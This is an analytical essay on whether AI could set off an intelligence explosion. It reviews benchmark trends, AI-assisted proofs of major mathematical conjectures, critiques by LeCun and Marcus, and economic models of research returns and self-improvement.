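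In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends partly on their expectation that strong AGI is not close.

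### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more bluntly that nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion. At the end of November 2025, he counted "exactly zero instances" in the sixty years since Good's paper. He reports that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds. He also says that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that no leading model had proposed, tested or deployed a new kind of design that its makers had not supplied.

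Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against Good's argument, which begins with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Nobody had such a machine in those years, so the argument gave no reason to expect an explosion. Those years are stronger evidence against the view that much less capable machines would be enough.

El Louadi's statistics are also less helpful than they look. His line of progress shows no sudden acceleration, but he calculated it by putting the growth of training compute into an established formula. That formula assumes a smooth relationship, so the line couldn't have shown a break caused by self-improvement. He also finds that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores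 on that test can't exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, however quickly the models were improving.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a software engineer's post from the time of GPT-4, suggests three ways to watch for a runaway. The first is to compare the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending, since progress that depends on exponentially rising spending is evidence against a runaway. The others are to track whether AI systems move on from routine coding to improving training methods or designing new kinds of network, and whether they become cheap to run compared with human researchers.

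Some evidence from 2026 bears on El Louadi's claims. Models solved open problems in mathematics, so they can no longer be described as merely rearranging solutions people had already found. Solving such problems is different from improving AI, but it makes his record of what models had never contributed to AI design a less reliable guide to what they will contribute. Bostrom's "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement are more relevant, as are the companies' reports of how much of their research they now give to AI. People still set the goals of that research, so none of this is the sustained, autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi said was missing.

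## Where machines already surpass people and where they fall short

Good, Chalmers, Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor can all accept that machines may become very capable and still disagree about whether the methods behind today's language models are enough to produce machines that are better than people in every area. Test results are the most direct evidence on this, but most tests cover only work that people do at a computer and that can be scored.

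### Two measures of general ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

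Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer shows how far ahead the newest models are.

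The single score that Epoch AI gives each model is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected. Old tests are too easy for the newest models and new tests are too hard for GPT-4, but the models in between have taken both kinds, so Epoch can place them all on one scale.

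On that scale, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 167 isn't necessarily 11 percent more intelligent than one that scores 150. The index is useful for ranking models and seeing whether progress is speeding up, but it can't show the proportionate increases in intelligence that Chalmers's chain of machines requires.

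### Tests that fell within months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

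The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been caused by faulty problems. But most of the rise must be real, because a model as good as Astra would have scored above 50 percent on the original Tier 4 even if 42 percent of its problems had been impossible to answer correctly.

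ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

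The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7 percent score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The foundation uses this harness for comparisons, and its score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9 percent score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help its model manage the information it has gathered during a long game. Someone who only wants to know what people can now build may reasonably prefer this score, since a superintelligence could include any software its makers chose. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

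### Proofs of open problems

The people who write FrontierMath problems already know the answers, but nobody knew the answer to the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cites as evidence. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity, in the mathematical sense. An idealised fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

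OpenAI had its model work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the computing cost millions of dollars.

Such proofs are too long for anyone to read quickly, so the companies also supply many of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. A computer can't check whether the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, so people have to do that.

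The most thorough checking so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with its model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof.

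By early December the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Date in 2026 | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Has a Lean proof; mathematicians think it is right, but with less confidence than for Riemann |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | 6 October | Varies; some have Lean proofs; OpenAI has withdrawn three and revised 14 |
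| Yang–Mills, first of two parts (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists are satisfied that the Lean code proves the right statement |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | 20 November | At last report, outsiders could not fully check it, because a file of numerical data was missing |

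UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, compares the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

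A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the company's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is right.

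The 722 manuscripts are harder to judge as a whole. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of groups of results is therefore less than a tenth of the number of problems. This fraction may understate the model's success rate, since OpenAI may have left out correct but minor answers, but it still suggests that the model can't solve every problem it is given.

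Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. Three out of 722 is few, but that count includes only errors found almost immediately.

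### How much of the mathematics is new?

People had already done work toward several of these results. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on closely related equations for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether their drafts had helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair published it. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training.

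Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

Solving the Yang–Mills problem requires proving that the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the "mass gap". OpenAI's model proved only the first, by extending methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that with ten Balabans "this would have been done by the 1990s". He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", because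 nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) draws much the same distinction as Ord between proving theorems and opening up new fields, using an example from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra. On this view, today's models produce work like Abel's but none like Galois's.

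James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, is delighted that someone has settled the Riemann hypothesis but notes that no person fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is unclear whether models will remain limited to proving existing conjectures. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

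One of Klainerman's reasons is that developers train models to improve a score, and he asks what score could have led anyone to discover calculus. But natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it still produced brains that discovered calculus. His point about training data is stronger. Published papers present finished ideas and leave out most of the thinking that led to them, so a model has few examples of how people invent a concept. Training a model on its own attempts may make up for this, but developers would need a way to recognise a good concept when the model produced one.

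### Reliability

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for most jobs. METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon at 80 percent reliability was about five times shorter than at 50 percent. The gap was wider when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent.

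The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that METR's 80 percent horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that pace, a fivefold gap is a delay of about ten months, so the gap is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

A model's horizon can be much shorter when the required success rate is higher. If its 50 percent horizon is ten hours and its 80 percent horizon is two, the same curve gives a 99 percent horizon of about three minutes. METR's data can't establish such a figure precisely, since a few badly designed tasks would distort it, but the example shows how a model can succeed at ten-hour tasks half the time and still be unfit to work without supervision.

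The same difficulty affects long tasks in ordinary computer programs, such as those in the OSWorld 2.0 test, where a model can get most of a task right and still not complete it. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 200-step task without error only 13 percent of the time. The ability to detect and correct mistakes matters more than a slightly better success rate at each step.

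### Learning on the job

Bostrom's comparison to a recruit who is always on the first day at work fits how companies use language models. Training sets the model's internal numbers. During a conversation the model can use whatever it has read so far, but the next conversation starts from the same numbers. A human employee can learn from a mistake and be better at the job within a week, and much better after a year.

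Developers can partly remedy this by letting a model keep written notes, giving it more to read at the start, or retraining it from time to time. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can now work out an unfamiliar game while playing it, and Astra's better result with OpenAI's harness suggests that managing information well helps a lot. But a game is short and its rules stay the same. A new employee has to learn over months which colleague to ask, what a particular client dislikes and why the last attempt failed, and nobody writes much of this down.

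Patel also considers this a serious weakness. He notes that models do best at well-defined coding tasks, which are a small part of information technology, a sector he puts at only 1 percent of the economy. According to The Week, Marcus uses the term "Klarna Effect" for employers boasting of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehiring people. Such cases show that some managers misjudged what the systems could do, but not how common the misjudgement is or whether newer models would do better.

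### Physical work

None of the results above involves physical work, which robots can't practise as quickly as AlphaZero practised chess. Klainerman, like Dreyfus, thinks having a body shapes human thought, and adds that cameras and mechanical limbs would not give a machine hunger, pain or fear. But Claude did not need a body to find steps in the Riemann proof.

Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, so a machine without hands could meet it. The machine would still have to understand the physical world at least as well as a surgeon or mechanic does, and tests in text and code give little evidence of whether it does.

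### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun thinks that language models lack this understanding and that making them larger won't supply it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as saying they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He often points out that a four-year-old, awake for only about 16,000 hours, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. Very little of what the child has seen is in any book. LeCun wants machines to learn a "world model" instead, mostly from video, so they can predict the consequences of an action and plan accordingly.

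His other argument is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then:

chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1 percent chance of error on each token and never recovers from an error, a 500-token answer will be right less than 1 percent of the time. The calculation is correct, but the assumption that models never recover is now clearly false. Developers train models to check their work and backtrack, and OpenAI reported that its Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens. If errors accumulated as the calculation assumes, that effort could not have produced a correct proof.

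Marcus's main objection is older than language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small neural network that learned to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even, so they ended in 0. When tested on an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person who sees that the output always matches the input applies that rule to any number, but the network had learned only what its examples had in common. Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a much larger scale, which is why they can do very well on familiar kinds of problem but fail badly when a problem is slightly unusual. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

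People who expect language models to keep improving reply that critics have been wrong before about the models' limits. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains it. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, two tests designed to be hard for AI, rose just as fast.

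This record is a good reason to distrust claims that no language model will ever do a particular task, but it is weaker evidence that models will eventually do everything. Tests tend to have clear scoring because they cannot be run without it, and developers also need clear scoring to train a model. The tests that models master quickly may therefore be a biased sample of human work, which also includes tasks that never become benchmarks, such as managing a difficult client for a year.

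The systems have also changed during the debate. LeCun's objections apply best to a program trained only to predict text. Astra has also learned from its own attempts at problems, and can run programs and keep notes. Marcus can fairly say that a model working with a proof checker is close to the combination he recommends. However, OpenAI reported that its model took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and then another 17 to translate it into Lean and verify it, which suggests that the checker was not essential to finding the proof.

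### Results that would change minds

In 2024 Marcus bet Brundage that AI would not be able to do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. Models are now close to that, although the mismatch Hansen found shows why somebody has to compare the computer-verifiable version with the written proof. The tasks that require a Nobel-quality discovery or a prize-worthy book are better tests of Marcus's position, because no automatic score can guide a model towards them.

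A proof of the mass gap by a model in the next year or two would count against the view that models only finish what people have started, particularly since Witten has said he doesn't expect one. A new concept from a model would also count against it if mathematicians adopted the concept in their own work. To test learning on the job, a company could have a model and a new employee start the same unfamiliar work together and compare them after six months, with no engineer retraining the model in between. If the model kept up, Bostrom's and Patel's main reservation about current systems would no longer apply.

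Enthusiasts should become less confident if scores on checkable problems keep rising for several years while models get no better at work that is hard to score. They should also worry if the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability stops growing while the length they can complete with 50 percent reliability continues to grow.

LeCun's best evidence would be a machine that was trained mainly on video and overtook language models while using far less data than they do. That would refute the claim that language models are enough to build superintelligence, but it would also give people another way to build it.

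## Whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research

Machines that could do AI research would speed it up at first, because a company could run many of them. To set off an intelligence explosion, each improvement would also have to take less time than the one before. Sevilla's reply to Thorstad showed that this can happen even if each doubling of capability takes 50 percent more work than the last, as long as each doubling also doubles the amount of work machines can do. Economists and AI researchers have modeled how the pace of progress depends on growing research effort and growing difficulty, and some have tried to measure the parameters in these models.

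### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many of the models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r describes how strongly current capability affects the rate of improvement. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, the rate less than doubles, so each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. If r is more than 1, the rate more than doubles, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's calculation.

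Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Even if r is above 1, dramatic change may not come soon. With r = 1.1 and the same starting point, capability takes ten years to reach infinity, and with r = 1.01 it takes a hundred.

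In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. People who use models that predict infinite growth expect something to stop it first. Even the best possible program for today's chips might fall far short of the best possible intelligence, and a machine might lack data about things that nobody has written down. These models can still describe most of the growth well if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

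Some measures can also become infinite without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between its failures. If it stops failing, that time is infinite, but the machine's success rate has only risen to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the model might still be bad at learning on the job.

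### Where the exponent comes from

The usual starting point is a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, measures crowding. Twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to growth in the number of people.

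Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the amount of computing. The amount of AI labour is then:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's law gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. In Sevilla's example, λ is 1 because there is no crowding, and β is about 0.58, so r is about 1.42.

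Other writers use r for λ ÷ β, which is about 1.7 in Sevilla's example. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, because λ ÷ β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but the values are otherwise not comparable. Using 1.7 as the exponent in the growth equation would predict a much faster explosion than the estimate supports.

The derivation also changes the meaning of A from capability to efficiency, so growth in A gives a company more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion and thinks it may be a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That seems right if they can already do every part of the research, but otherwise running more of them won't help with the parts that only people can do.

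*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference. In the model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do only some of them. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more work on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI improved only in efficiency, the speed of research would be limited by the tasks left to human researchers.

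### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. His counterexample is:

dA/dt = A × log A

If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. A could grow this way if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

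By itself this would matter little, since a little crowding would be enough to slow the growth. The time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time, matters more. The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company may have to train a new model for months before the model can help design its successor.

Suppose each round of AI improvement takes at least a month. Ten years then contain at most 120 rounds. Even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous finite number, the result after 120 rounds is still finite. The same reasoning applies to any minimum time per round and any date, so capability cannot reach infinity as long as such a minimum exists.

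Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite period and the improvements add up without limit. The rounds may not fit even if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on have a total length that grows without limit, whereas rounds that each take half as long as the last fit into a finite period. The improvements don't need to get bigger, since adding 1 to A every round would meet the second condition.

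*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay, along with how much research productivity rises as AI improves and how much harder each advance makes the next. Its model covers the whole AI development process because an improvement may lose some of its value during testing, training and deployment.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but repeating that without changing the model would probably soon stop helping. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would first speed up while machines took over the work and the generation time fell, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further,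 and finally level off.

This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but not a very reassuring one. Ord himself notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Why measurements can't settle it

Suppose that AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, capability would still be finite on every date. Anyone who assumed the power-law equation would wrongly conclude that capability will become infinite in finite time. Ord argues that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback. Measurements over a limited period can't settle that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because the feedback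 might later strengthen or fade.

The value of r is also hard to measure in practice. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, capability after two years is 6.2 if r is 0.9, 7.4 if r is 1 and 9.3 if r is 1.1. Someone with noisy test scores could easily fail to tell these values of r apart, even though they lead to very different futures.

One of Ord's results makes measurement easier. If a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so a true singularity would appear on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had admitted that intelligence might explode on one scale and not on another, such as a logarithmic one. That is true of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

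### Are ideas in AI getting harder to find?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate λ ÷ β from the history of a field. The simplest, which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists used in 2020, divides the growth rate of the field's output by the growth rate of its research effort. If output doubles twice while effort doubles once, the returns to research are 2.

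Research productivity can fall even when returns are well above 1. Bloom and colleagues found the kind of falling productivity that Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of research, so the returns were about 5.

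Better chips didn't set off runaway progress in chip research, because people did the research, and a better chip does not produce more chip designers. The record shows that progress slows when the number of researchers stays the same. We can't infer from it what would happen if each improvement also enlarged the workforce, as Good and his successors imagined. A figure for transistors is also weak evidence about the returns in AI software.

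Estimates for software are less certain. Erdil and colleagues tried several statistical methods on computer chess and other kinds of program, including the chess program Stockfish. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish needed less and less computing to play at a given level, with a sudden improvement in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. It is unclear whether to compare this progress with the number of people working on the leading chess programs or the number writing game-playing programs of any kind. The choice matters because in a young field the smaller group can grow much faster. The data are often so poor that Erdil and colleagues can't statistically rule out that extra research effort has no effect. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, say these results make returns above the threshold possible, but that the evidence is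 imperfect and differs from field to field.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident that better AI can keep speeding up AI research. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that software was probably improving faster. In their model, progress would therefore keep accelerating once AI systems could do all the research, perhaps producing far better systems within months on the same computers.

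A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adds an estimate of how far software is from its limits, which matters because an explosion that begins near those limits would be small. But both this report and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence that the returns are high.

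Estimates based only on the number of researchers also leave out the computing used for experiments, which AI companies have rapidly increased along with their staff. If much of the progress came from the extra experiments, such estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, a mistake Erdil and colleagues had warned about.

In 2026, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with spending. Noahpinion reports that they found progress had sped up, but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. From this comparison and an economic model, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ.

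### The 15 percent threshold

The estimates above describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the help that AI gives now is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or more computing. They multiply three numbers, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

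return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research has been estimated at about 1. By one estimate, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen by two thirds each year, so efficiency has tripled annually. The number of researchers and the computing used for experiments have also each roughly tripled every year.

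Using Epoch's index (ECI), they get 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, so gaining one ECI point through better software takes about a 15 percent increase in efficiency. Because the return to research is 1, research effort also has to rise by about 15 percent, or progress will slow. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

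Nobody has properly measured the middle number, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have more recently said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

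They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also depends on computing power, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple the amount of research. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4 percent.

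The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

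The result gives reasonable grounds to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026. But it is a poor guide to how soon one might begin, because 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from doing little research to doing a lot. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An acceleration such as the one METR has measured at Anthropic isn't conclusive either, since AI can speed up research without the speed-up sustaining itself.

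Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to almost nothing, the total would fall by almost half, and progress would stop until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think an acceleration is more likely at first in "narrow" abilities, such as making programs run faster, than in everything people do for a living. The efficiency of a company's software could then increase explosively without the company getting a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

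### Can researchers replace experiments?

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing, so if a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no more computers, most of them might have to wait for a turn. Economists describe how far one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu combine computing for research, K, and research labour, L, as follows:

research effort = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

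The weight γ is the importance of computing relative to labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds everything back. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) If computing stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight, research effort is:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
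|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast, no matter how many machines do it. An explosion from software alone then requires β to be below zero, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. With σ above 1, an explosion again requires λ to be greater than β.

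The limit on the speed-up could still be high. If σ is 0.5 and computing has a weight of only one tenth, research can become up to ten times as fast before the shortage of computing prevents further acceleration. This rules out an endless runaway but still allows ten years' worth of progress in a single year.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. They calculated σ = 2.58 from the size of this response, which means that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

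They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, because results from a small model may not hold for a large one. Under this assumption, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run, not on its total amount of computing. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

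The estimates conflict because they measure the price of computing differently. In both, companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on people. One estimate uses the price of a unit of computing, which was falling, so companies appear to have switched from people to the cheaper input. The other uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the best models, which was rising because those models grew so fast. If companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, they must have been unable to do without it.

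The data don't show which of these accounts is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used to train models. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The other estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

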